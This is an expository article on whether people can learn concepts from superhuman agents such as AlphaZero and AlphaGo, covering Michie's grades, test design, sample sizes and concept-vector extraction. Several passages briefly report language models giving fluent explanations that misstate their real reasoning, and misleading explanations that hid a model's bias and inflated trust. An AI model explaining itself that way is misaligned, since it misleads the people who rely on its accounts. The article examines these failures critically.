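# How learned agents can teach people the concepts they have acquired

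## What it means for an agent to teach what it has learned

Machine learning programs improve at a task through data or practice, without a programmer writing out the rules, and some now do particular tasks better than any person. Their knowledge is stored in a very large collection of numbers that nobody can simply read. A small field of research asks whether people can learn some of that knowledge well enough to use it without the machine. The idea goes back at least to 1988, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie defined the highest grade of machine learning as the kind that improves human performance. Researchers began testing this on people much later, at first using simple logical definitions and more recently working with chess grandmasters.

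*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a chess position in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the game, instead moves the queen to c1, on White's back rank. The move captures nothing and gives no check. It starts a slow transfer of White's pieces to the other side of the board, which takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to reorganise. A trained player therefore has good reasons to distrust the move, but according to the paper, this plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

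A player who analyzes this position with a chess engine gets the queen move, a score that ranks it above the rook capture, and the predicted line of play. She can play through the line, see the attack fade, and agree. A week later she reaches a different position where a slow regrouping is again correct and a capture again looks natural, and she captures. The engine's output had shown her the better move in the first position, but not which features of that position made the slow plan right. Schut and colleagues point out that people have mostly used engines this way, to evaluate particular positions and moves.

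The engine's output explains a single decision by justifying it, and it succeeds if it gives a person good grounds for accepting or rejecting that decision. Teaching explains a whole class of decisions, and succeeds if the person later makes such decisions well on her own. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In their view, interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, has mostly treated explanation as a means to another end, such as debugging a system or deciding whether to trust it, whereas a teacher's success depends on what the student comprehends. But a player can feel that she understands the queen move and still be unable to find another like it, so a stricter test is how she plays in new positions without the engine.

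Justification may be all that someone needs to accept or reject a single recommendation. But a good result achieved with an AI system's help is not evidence that the person has learned anything. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) reports a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI system did better on average than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone. The gain over people working alone could occur without any learning. For example, a weak player who copies an engine's moves plays superbly, but only while the engine is available.

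### The machinery behind the move

An agent is a trained system that chooses actions or answers. AlphaZero is one, and the term also covers a classifier that sorts photographs of birds into species when people use it as a teacher. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. AlphaZero's policy is held in a neural network rather than written down by anyone. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes a number from the numbers in the layer before. These numbers are the network's activations for a given input. For a chess position, the activations at each layer amount to an internal description of that position, and if AlphaZero has anything like an idea of "regroup on the other wing", researchers can look for traces of it there.

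The network was trained by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy so that choices that led to more reward become more likely. The reward is a number that reflects how well things turned out, which in chess means a win, a draw or a loss. AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate.

The program also looks ahead before it moves, using tree search. It works through possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) compares this with the way human players look ahead in their heads. Older chess programs tried to examine every move, since a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, samples some lines and deliberately leaves others out, and it worked far better in Go. AlphaZero combines this kind of search with its network,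 which proposes moves and estimates how good a position is, so the queen move came from both trained judgement and calculation.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Once trained, it can answer questions and hold a conversation. It can be the agent whose knowledge people want to learn, or it can put another system's knowledge into words.

The source of a chess move matters a good deal to someone trying to teach it. Schut and colleagues list several possible sources of superhuman ability: computing power, new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people lack. Computing power can't be taught, because no lessons will let a person examine as many positions as a computer does. If a move were right only because of some tactical accident deep in the search, a player could memorise it but would learn nothing else from it. Schut and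 colleagues therefore set computing power aside and look for the other two.

### Concepts that only a machine has

What an agent teaches is usually called a "concept". Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. The knowledge must be useful, meaning that it helps to solve a task, and the unit must be minimal, with irrelevant material removed. In their everyday example, someone who understands what a beak is can recognize beaks on birds she has never seen and teach the idea to someone else. Schut and colleagues test whether a candidate is a concept by checking whether it can be transferred to another agent and help that agent with a task.

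Some researchers instead define a concept as a high-level feature that people can understand, and others as an abstract idea of any kind. If a concept must be something people already understand, then by definition no concept can belong only to a machine. Defining a concept through transfer leaves open whether such concepts exist, and it doesn't require a concept to have a name. "Beak" is a clear name for a simple concept, but the idea behind the queen move is roughly that of manoeuvring pieces dynamically across the whole board, and Schut and colleagues warn that such labels oversimplify. A teacher who can't say what the concept is has to convey it some other way, which is one reason examples matter so much in this work.

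Let H stand for what people know, together with the abilities this knowledge gives them, and let M stand for the same in machines. "Know" is shorthand here, meaning that a system carries the information and that its choices can depend on it. People and machines both know some things, only people know others, and only machines know those in the region written M−H.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's network after training, although the program never saw a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. An agent that shares many of a person's concepts ought to be easier to learn from than one that shares none. But finding a concept in a network's activations shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it to choose moves.

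The standard example for the machine-only region comes from Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that surprised both Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and Plaat notes that Go players now study its games for ideas. However, one brilliant move is weak evidence of a concept. AlphaGo might have found it by calculation alone, and even if it didn't, people can't learn from a single example where else the idea applies.

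Chess is a good place to look for machine concepts that people lack. Centuries of play give a fair estimate of H, what people already know, and Elo ratings measure the strength of both people and programs, so researchers can check whether a supposedly new idea is useful. People have distilled patterns from AlphaZero's games by hand. Schut and colleagues object that this approach interprets the machine in human terms, so it tends to find concepts that people and the machine share. They instead searched AlphaZero's internals without human labels and taught the concepts they found to four grandmasters, who afterwards chose moves closer to AlphaZero's.

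The concepts were less alien than the phrase "machine-only knowledge" suggests. They often combined familiar chess ideas in ways or circumstances that go against traditional principles. The queen move fits this pattern, since every strong player knows how to regroup pieces but doesn't sense that this is the moment to do it. The boundary of H also depends on whose knowledge we count. Nearly everything in AlphaZero is new to a beginner, including what any club player could teach him, and much of the practical value of learning from machines may lie in things that other people already know.

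Ordinary tutoring software can look similar to the learner, but it teaches what people already know. Whoever builds an algebra tutor already has the topics, a suitable order for them, the right answers and the mistakes pupils usually make, so the software only has to deliver the material. A language model that coaches someone through fractions belongs in this group too, however sophisticated it is, because people knew fractions first. When the knowledge begins in the agent, researchers have to work out what the topics are. Nobody has taught the material before, so nobody knows where learners usually go wrong, and the answer key is often the agent's own output. Kim and colleagues raise this last difficulty about superhuman knowledge in general, since people can hardly validate directly what is beyond them. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a classifier may teach bird species that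 ornithologists have known for centuries, but what it has learned about telling them apart needn't match the field guide.

### Michie's three grades

Michie's scheme, as King describes it, classifies learning systems by how they convey what they learn. A weak system predicts better as it learns from data. A strong system also expresses what it has learned in an explicit symbolic form, such as a readable rule. An ultra-strong system communicates what it has learned so that people perform measurably better than they could by studying the data alone. AlphaZero is one of the best chess players ever made, but on its own it is weak by this standard because it does not express what it has learned in a form people can read.

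The final clause of the ultra-strong grade is the demanding one. People can learn from examples on their own, so a higher score after a lesson might only reflect time spent with the material. Michie's comparison with people who study the examples alone rules out that explanation. It also makes "this model is interpretable" a prediction about how people will perform, so a developer can't settle the claim by inspecting the rule and finding it clear. King reports that Muggleton and colleagues were the first to meet the criterion in an experiment, in 2018, with a logical definition that people could apply to new cases but could not reliably work out from the examples.

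Accounts of the grade differ on whose performance must improve. King writes of the human's own performance. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) refers to "joint performance", but also requires that the user come to understand the hypotheses. Without that requirement, a chess player who merely copies an engine's moves would achieve high joint performance. The person's own performance is the safer measure for teaching, and experimenters have adopted it. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) compare people who have briefly studied a machine's output with people who have briefly studied only the examples, testing both groups on new cases without the material in front of them.

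Teaching through well-chosen examples seems wrong to exclude, though a strict reading of Michie's grades would exclude it. Each grade includes the one below it, so an ultra-strong system must produce a symbolic statement. But if a player studies a set of positions and can then find moves like the queen move for herself, it is hard to see why the lack of such a statement should count against the lesson. Ai and colleagues place no limit on the form of the machine's output, and past successes have used text and images as well as logic programs. A looser reading drops the symbolic requirement and keeps Michie's comparison, which is the valuable part of his scheme.

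### From the agent to the learner

Work aimed at that comparison follows a rough order. Researchers first decide what the learner should be able to do unaided, and write a test for it. They then find a concept in the agent, or pick out the part of its policy worth teaching. They put it into a form that people can learn from, such as examples, a demonstration of the agent at work, a rule or a dialogue, and adapt it to what the learner already believes. They check the explanation before anyone sees it, then teach and give the test. Writing the test early helps because a test written after the lesson tends to measure whatever the lesson happened to do well.

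The knowledge has to survive three links on the way, and each can break while the others hold.

An agent that is better than people overall can still be wrong in particular cases. King notes that a system trained on the scientific literature may reproduce the literature's consensus even where it is mistaken. Good teaching then makes matters worse, because it helps people learn the error more efficiently.

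An explanation may misdescribe the agent. A faithful explanation describes what the agent actually uses to decide, but an explanation can be fluent without being faithful. King warns that language models can produce persuasive accounts that do not reflect the real basis of their conclusions. Something similar can happen when they describe another system. Ai and colleagues had language models explain a learned strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Some of the explanations that other language models scored highly ignored the structure of the circuit, which is a critical error. The researchers caught it because they read the candidates themselves before choosing which ones to show to people.

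The learner may also fail to learn. In the same study, the selected explanations had passed that human check and the language models had rated them highly, yet people who read them did no better than people who taught themselves. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that some machine explanations left people performing significantly worse than those who had learned without help.

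A good final score does not prove that all three links held. An unfaithful explanation may happen to contain a useful rule, so that people improve without learning what the agent knows. And if the test counts agreement with the agent as success, as it did for the grandmasters, learners get as much credit for absorbing the agent's mistakes as for absorbing its insights. That risk is modest in chess, because the outcome of the game eventually shows who was right. In a field such as medicine or science, that check may be slow, expensive or unavailable, and the test then needs a source of correct answers other than the agent.

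## Deciding what the learner should be able to do, and how to test it

To count as having learned a chess concept, a player should at least be able to find the right move in positions she has never seen. Suppose a club player has studied twenty positions in which AlphaZero regroups its pieces instead of attacking. The easiest test is to ask her for the right move in one of those twenty, but she may simply remember the board. A tester can also ask her what AlphaZero would play in a new position, whether or not she likes the move.

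A harder goal is transfer, which means using what she learned on a different but related task. Ai and colleagues tested for it in their fault-finding study by training people on electrical circuits, then giving them five problems about circuits, five about a clog in water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The best strategy in all three is to choose the check that comes closest to halving the remaining possibilities. Someone who had learned only facts about circuits would get no help from them on the list problems.

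Retention, meaning performance on a test after a delay, is harder still. A skill that fades within days is of little use, but experimenters often test people within minutes of the lesson. Even within a single session, some participants in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) found it difficult to remember what they had learned about a model's behaviour until they were tested.

This ordering is approximate, since a person can retain a memorised answer for years and never solve anything new. Predicting the agent is the hardest goal to place, because it is a different skill from doing the task.

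### Predicting the agent and doing the task

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) uses graduate admissions as an example. An applicant reads past applications and the committee's decisions on them, then tries to predict its decisions on new ones. If the committee also gives its reasons, she should predict better, and the improvement measures how informative the reasons were. Suppose the committee undervalues applicants from small colleges. She may learn to predict this perfectly, but if she later joined the committee and applied what she had learned, she would turn away the same good candidates.

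Hase and Bansal designed their test to distinguish predicting a network's output from knowing the correct answer. They asked people to predict whether a neural network would label a new film review as positive, or a new census record as belonging to someone who earned more than $50,000 a year. They chose the cases so that the network was right on half of them, which meant that a person who always predicted the true answer would match the network only half the time. Adopting the network's outputs as answers would also give 50% accuracy, even for someone who could predict them perfectly.

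The choice of task can change a study's conclusions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) simulated an AI system that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food, and that was wrong a quarter of the time. In one online experiment, people saw the true fat content and predicted the system's decision. In another, they made the decision themselves with the system's advice. The explanations either showed similar plates or listed the ingredients the system had recognised. People predicting the system's decisions preferred and trusted the similar plates, while those making their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they spotted the system's errors better with the similar plates. A designer who ran only the prediction experiment would have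 misjudged which explanations people preferred when making decisions. Neither experiment tested what people could do afterwards without the system.

According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), few studies measure whether explanations help people give the correct answer rather than the model's answer. Learning to predict the agent's answers is a sensible goal for someone who must decide when to overrule it. If the goal is skill at the task, agreement with the agent is a fair substitute for correctness only when the agent is nearly always right. Schut and colleagues could assume this of AlphaZero, but Hase and Bansal's network misjudged about one film review in five.

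### Three formulas

Learning gain describes one person, or the average of a group:

learning gain = unaided score after teaching − unaided score before teaching

"Unaided" means that the person can see neither the agent's answers nor its explanations. The explanatory effect compares two groups that have studied the same material, only one of them with explanations:

explanatory effect = mean unaided score with explanations − mean unaided score without them

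This measure quantifies Michie's comparison. Ai and colleagues call a system ultra-strong only if the value is above zero, as supported by a suitable statistical test.

For simulation accuracy, let f(x) be the agent's answer on a new case x, let g(x) be the learner's prediction of that answer, and let n be the number of cases:

simulation accuracy = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) ÷ n

This last formula does not include the true answer, so a learner can have high simulation accuracy and still do the task badly. Pruthi and colleagues require the explanations to be hidden during the test, because an explanation can reveal the agent's answer. In an extreme case, an explanation might highlight the first word of a text when the agent's answer is "negative" and the second word when it is "positive". A reader who noticed this pattern could predict the agent's answers perfectly without knowing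 anything about how it decides.

An invented example shows why learning gain alone is not enough. A researcher randomly assigns 128 club players to two groups of 64. Everyone takes a test of 20 positions, spends half an hour studying AlphaZero's moves in 30 other positions, then takes a second test of 20 new positions. One group also gets explanations of the moves.

| Group (invented figures) | Mean score before | Mean score after | Learning gain |
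|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Without explanations | 8 | 11 | 3 |

The explanatory effect is 13 − 11 = 2 points, which is all the researcher can attribute to the explanations. The first group gained five points, but the players without explanations also gained three, perhaps from studying the positions, getting used to the test, or taking an easier second test. Whatever the reason, it applied to both groups, so a report on the first group alone would overstate the effect of the explanations. If the groups had started from different averages by chance, the researcher could compare their gains instead.

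### Comparison groups

Researchers use several kinds of comparison group, and they rule out different rival accounts of a rise in scores.

A group with no teaching takes both tests and does something unrelated in between. Its gain measures how much people improve because the test has become familiar or the second set of questions is easier. Researchers can also balance out any difference in difficulty by giving half the people in every group the two sets in reverse order. But comparison with a no-teaching group can't rule out that the taught players improved only because they spent half an hour thinking about chess, since almost any half-hour of chess might help.

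Adding a self-study group that spends equal time on the task rules out that account. But explanations take time to read, so if both groups get half an hour, the group with explanations will probably see fewer examples. If both groups instead study the same number of examples at their own pace, that group will probably take longer. Hase and Bansal fixed the number of examples, and they acknowledge that one could fix the time instead. Fixing the time seems better for teaching, because a lesson takes up the learner's time.

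When the comparison group studies the same examples and answers, the researcher can also rule out that people learned only from the examples. Hase and Bansal report that no earlier test of how well people predict a model had included this control. They compared each person with herself. She saw 16 examples with the network's outputs, predicted its outputs on new cases, returned to the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then predicted the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone. This is a little too strong, because she had also had a second look at the examples and a second try at the questions. The extra practice probably didn't matter much, since average accuracy changed by less than three percentage points for four of the five explanation methods. They could have checked this with a group that repeated the process without explanations.

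Small differences in what the groups see can spoil the comparison. In the fault-finding study, people who received explanations also saw highlights in the feedback on their practice answers, and the self-study group did not. If the explanation group had done better, the highlights might have been part of the reason.

Including a group that reads an expert's explanation helps researchers interpret a machine's failure to teach. If people learn from the expert's text but not from the machine's, the machine's text is probably at fault. If they learn from neither, the lesson may be too short for the skill, or the test may be too crude to detect what they learned. Ai and colleagues included such a group, and across all participants it did not do significantly better than self-study either, so the trial doesn't clearly show whether the machine's explanations were at fault. Among people who had done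 well on their first problem, the expert's text did seem to help with circuits, but this finding was exploratory and needs a new trial to confirm it.

### How many people a study needs

Scores vary from person to person, so two groups will differ somewhat even if the explanations do nothing. Researchers usually express the size of an effect as d, the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the standard deviation in the invented example is 4 points, the explanatory effect of 2 points gives d = 0.5, by convention a medium effect.

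A study has 80% power if it would detect a real effect of the stated size four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a good approximation for two equal groups is

people in each group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.5 the formula gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.25, or about 63. An exact calculation gives 64 per group, which is why the example has 128 players. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people, around 250 in each group. Even with 64 in each group, the researcher's estimate of 2 points has a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

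Many studies of explanation are smaller than this. Ai and colleagues had 40 people in the self-study group, 62 with machine explanations and 42 with the expert's. By the same approximation, the comparison between self-study and machine explanations had 80% power only for effects of about d = 0.57 or more, so their result doesn't rule out a small benefit. Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 answers from only 32 people, spread over ten combinations of data and explanation method. Collecting many answers from each person doesn't make up for having few people, because one person may just be good at the task. Their margins of error ran from about 8 to 13 percentage points. The clearest success was LIME, a method that lists the features that contributed most to the network's output. It raised accuracy on the census records by about 11 points, with a margin of error of about 9.

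### Ratings of clarity and satisfaction

People judge their own learning badly, so asking them whether an explanation was clear, or whether they learned from it, is a poor substitute for testing them, though it is much easier. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) showed this in introductory physics courses at Harvard, in an unusually well-controlled experiment that did not involve AI.

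The researchers randomly assigned 149 students to two groups. For a class on static equilibrium, one group heard a polished lecture while the other worked on the problems in small groups before seeing the solutions. For a class on fluids, the groups swapped methods. Both methods used the same handouts, slides and solutions, and differed only in whether students tried the problems first. Because every student experienced both methods, differences between students could not explain the result. This crossover design is harder to use when there is only one concept to teach, because students can't unlearn it before the second lesson. One author wrote the tests from a list of learning objectives without seeing the course materials, and the instructors did not see the tests.

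At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then answered 12 multiple-choice questions. After the active class, they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. A department that chose its teaching method by this survey would have picked the one that led to lower test scores. Deslauriers and colleagues suggest that students took the extra effort of active work as a sign that they were learning less, while a fluent lecture gave them a false sense of mastery. A clear, well-organised explanation of a chess move could easily give a learner the same false sense of mastery. However, the students took the test on the same day, so the experiment didn't measure which method helps them remember more later.

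Ratings don't always err in this direction. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomised trial in which students felt they learned more in the active sessions, and suggests that these older students may judge their own learning better. Because the bias seems to vary with the learners and the material, researchers can't apply a standard correction and have to give a test.

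The evidence from explanations of AI systems is weaker but similar. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the network gave its output. On the census records, a composite of several kinds of explanation got the second-highest average, 5.1, but it barely changed people's accuracy. For film reviews, a one-point higher rating went with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Nobody could choose an explanation on the basis of these ratings, though Hase and Bansal note that the results don't prove ratings are useless. Misleading explanations can also raise people's trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it.

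### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Experiments with volunteers rarely last more than an hour or two, so researchers have to use existing records of what people did to study what experts learn from a superhuman agent over years. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied about 5.86 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, drawn from up to the first 60 moves of each game. Superhuman programs became available in the year after AlphaGo's 2016 match, so the records cover decades before the change and several years after it.

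Shin and colleagues used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to judge moves played decades apart by the same standard. For each position, KataGo chose its best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's move. Their index of decision quality is 100% minus the difference between the two estimates. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the professional's 49%, the professional's move scores 97%. The statistical model adjusts for who was playing, so an influx of stronger players could not by itself produce a rise in estimated quality.

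The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–17. This might mean only that professionals had memorised the program's moves. That is plausible for the opening, where players have always learned standard sequences. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind's AlphaGo team says that players now study the corner patterns that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, invented. Memorisation may account for part of the gain, but tests by Shin and colleagues show that it can't account for all of it. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by then almost every game has reached a position not seen in any earlier game, so players have little to recite. Players also responded better when an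 opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

To test the title's claim about novelty, Shin and colleagues also found the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves new to the dataset. Because the pool of old games grows every year, this novel move should come later over time. It did before 2016, but afterwards it came markedly earlier. Before superhuman programs, novel moves scored about 0.61 percentage points below other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Novel moves then improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which narrowed the average gap to about 0.09 points. The rise in novelty remained when the researchers added 600,000 moves from the program's own games to the pre-2016 record, so that copying the program would no longer count as new.

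Because every professional lived through the same years, a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of these programs from that of anything else that changed at the time. The review *Computers and chess masters* describes later evidence from a natural experiment, by Shin and others, on Go players in the Korean Army who had no access to the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The soldiers are much closer to a proper comparison group, though military service may change more than a player's access to software. The timing also points to the programs more than to the shock of the match. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves began to match such a program's choices much more often in 2017, when one became available to the public.

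This kind of data can't answer some questions. Shin and colleagues leave open whether greater novelty caused the better play or merely came with it. They also measured quality with the same sort of program that players now study with, so a player who picked up one of its errors would score higher for it. This is probably a small problem, because the programs are much stronger than human players. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185, and no human player has passed 3,900. The improvement lasted for years, but that doesn't show that players retained what they learned, because professionals kept studying with the programs throughout.

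The study also can't measure the effect of explanations, because it didn't compare players who received them with players who saw only the programs' moves and evaluations. It does suggest that professional players can learn a good deal from a superhuman agent without anyone first extracting its concepts for them. A method for teaching those concepts should have to teach players more than this kind of self-study does.

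### Judging a study

These questions expose most of the weak points in a claim that people learned from an agent:

- Did people work on new cases, with the agent and its explanations out of sight?
- Did the score count true answers or agreement with the agent, and where did the true answers come from?
- Did a comparison group study the same examples for the same time?
- Did the researchers assign people to groups at random?
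- Were the groups large enough for the effect in question (about 64 people each for a medium one)?
- If the study claims transfer or retention, did it include a different task or a delayed test?
- Does the conclusion rest on test scores, or on what people said about the lesson?

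## Finding new concepts in AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

The four grandmasters in the AlphaZero study practised ideas that researchers had first picked out of the program, whereas the Go professionals worked from a program's moves and evaluations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) first described the work in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a preprint (a paper released before peer review), and the journal PNAS published a revised article in 2025. The preprint gives the players' scores as percentages and describes the sessions in more detail, while the article gives the number of puzzles each player solved.

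To find a known concept such as "king safety" in a network, a researcher can collect positions with safe and unsafe kings and look for activations that differ between them. Unknown concepts are harder to find because nobody can label examples of them. Whenever AlphaZero searches, however, it selects one line of play over the others, and Schut and colleagues used those selections in place of labels.

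### From a preferred line to a concept vector

They first needed positions where AlphaZero's choice probably depended on something advanced. They took two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, and searched AlphaZero's games for positions where the versions' policies disagreed about the best move. By the Elo formula, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. Both versions were already very strong, so whatever separates them is something AlphaZero learned late in training and is unlikely to be a beginner's idea.

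For each position, the researchers ran the tree search and recorded the line of play it chose, along with a rejected line that the search had valued less or visited less often. In the position described earlier, where White can regroup or attack, the chosen line begins with the queen's retreat to c1, and a rejected line might begin with the rook capture on h5.

Schut and colleagues distinguish three reasons why the search might choose one line over another. The chosen line may build something up, such as the activity of White's pieces. It may avoid something, such as the loss of a piece; chess players call this prophylaxis. Or the two lines may be about equally good and the choice arbitrary. An arbitrary choice can't reveal a concept, so the researchers discarded pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts.

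The next step turns a preference into numbers. Each position along a line produces a list of activations, z, in a given layer of the network. A concept vector v is a list of the same length, with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a single number, v·z, which serves as a score for how strongly the position shows the concept. For a plan that builds something up, the chosen line should score at least as high as the rejected line at every step:

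minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t from 1 to T

Here d is the number of activations in the layer, T is the length of the line, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the chosen and rejected lines. For a plan that avoids something, the inequality is reversed. If the concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, the comparison uses every second step.

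The method keeps each concept minimal by minimising the sum of the weights' absolute values (the L1 norm), which tends to set most of the weights to exactly zero. The problem is also convex, meaning that if no small change improves a solution, no other solution is better, so standard software can solve it reliably.

Taken literally, the formula has a useless answer. A vector of zeros satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum. A working version has to exclude it somehow, for example by requiring the chosen line to score higher by a margin of at least 1. An invented layer with only three activations shows what happens then:

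| Step (invented figures) | Chosen line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 1, 4) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (5, 2, 3) | (3, 3, 2) | (2, −1, 1) |

The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives the chosen line a margin of exactly 1 at both steps, and no vector with a smaller sum does this. Only the first activation is consistently higher in the chosen line. The second is equal in both lines at the first step, and the third is lower in the chosen line at one step and higher at the other, so both get a weight of zero.

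The real layers are much larger, so a single comparison between two lines is very weak evidence. Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off later, after one or more moves of the chosen line. The last branching point comes well before the end, to give each rejected line room to develop. If the chosen line is ten positions deep, their rule gives five branching points and at most 50 comparisons. One of the layers they searched has 16,384 activations, so a great many vectors could satisfy 50 inequalities, and the sparsest one needn't represent the idea behind the move. The extra comparisons narrow the choice and make it less likely that one vector mixes several ideas, but they can't eliminate the problem. The researchers expected many of their vectors to represent familiar concepts or fit only the position they came from, so most of the work is filtering them.

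The method also assumes that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, so a weighted sum of the activations can detect it. Schut and colleagues call this a strong assumption with a surprising amount of evidence behind it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* provides part of that evidence, but only for concepts that people had already named. Concepts that only the machine has might take a different form, and a weighted sum would then miss them.

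### Checks on familiar concepts

Before relying on vectors for unknown concepts, the researchers tested the method on concepts that already have human labels. The constraints are simpler here because labelled positions can replace the contrast between lines. The vector should give a score of zero or more to any position where the concept is present. One can then test the vector on positions not used to find it. According to the 2025 article, the method found good vectors from relatively little data. This shows that the optimisation can recover a real concept, but not that any particular vector found without labels is one, since there is no label to compare it with.

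A vector may also track a concept accurately but play no part in the network's decisions. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues describe a test for this called concept amplification. They push the network's activations z further along the concept vector v, in effect replacing z with z + αv for some positive α, and see how the network's play changes. If the push makes the network better at positions that call for the concept, the later layers must respond to that direction, which correlation alone could not show. A mere change in play would not be enough evidence, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb it.

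The main text of the 2025 article omits amplification and instead describes a test of whether a concept improves another agent's play. This test is more relevant to teaching, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a concept could help another agent find good moves without being what led AlphaZero to choose them.

### Can another agent learn it?

The first filter tests what Schut and colleagues call teachability. They looked for prototypes of each candidate vector, which are positions that show the concept clearly. To find them, they ran AlphaZero's search on a large set of positions and kept those where the vector's inequalities held again, meaning that the chosen line scored at least as high as a rejected line at every step. They then randomly split the prototypes into a training set and a test set.

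The student model was AlphaZero itself at an earlier stage of training. It had to understand chess, because nobody could teach the whole game from a few prototypes, but it also had to lack the concept. The researchers measured this with

overlap = (number of prototypes where the student model and AlphaZero prefer the same move) ÷ (number of prototypes)

and chose the latest saved version of AlphaZero whose overlap was below 0.2. They then adjusted the student model to reduce the sum, over the training prototypes, of KL(π_t(x), π_s(x)). In this expression π_t(x) and π_s(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student model give to each possible move in position x. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Finally they measured the overlap again on the test prototypes, which the student model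 had never seen and so could not have memorised.

Learning almost anything from a much stronger program might improve a weaker one, so the researchers trained a second copy of the student model on random positions from AlphaZero's games, labelled with AlphaZero's play in the same way. In the examples they show, the copy trained on prototypes did clearly better on new prototypes than the copy trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small training set, the prototype-trained copy agreed with AlphaZero as often as versions that had gone through 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of ordinary self-play.

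The copy trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the copy trained on random positions, which makes this comparison harder to interpret. If the prototypes taught only one concept, the advantage should have been mostly confined to positions where that concept applies. The concepts may be useful in many positions, or the prototypes may be more instructive than average, since the method selects positions where AlphaZero has a clear plan. Schut and colleagues tried to address this by choosing random positions that also had meaningful plans, which helps but may not make the two sets equally instructive. A comparison with prototypes of a different concept would have been a better test of whether the student model had learned this one.

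This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The article links that figure to the rule for choosing the student model, which required overlap below 0.2. Earlier versions of AlphaZero may therefore have already had some of the discarded concepts, and the student model may have failed to learn others.

Passing the filter is weak evidence that a person could learn the concept. The student model has the same kind of network as its teacher and was already on the way to acquiring the same knowledge. It also trains on the same positions 50 times, with the probability of every move in each position, whereas a grandmaster would get four puzzles and a line of play for each.

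### Is it new to people?

The second filter compares AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. They calculated the rank of each set, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. Two activations that always rise and fall in fixed proportion add only one to the rank. The researchers use rank as a rough substitute for the number of concepts in the games.

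| Layer | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

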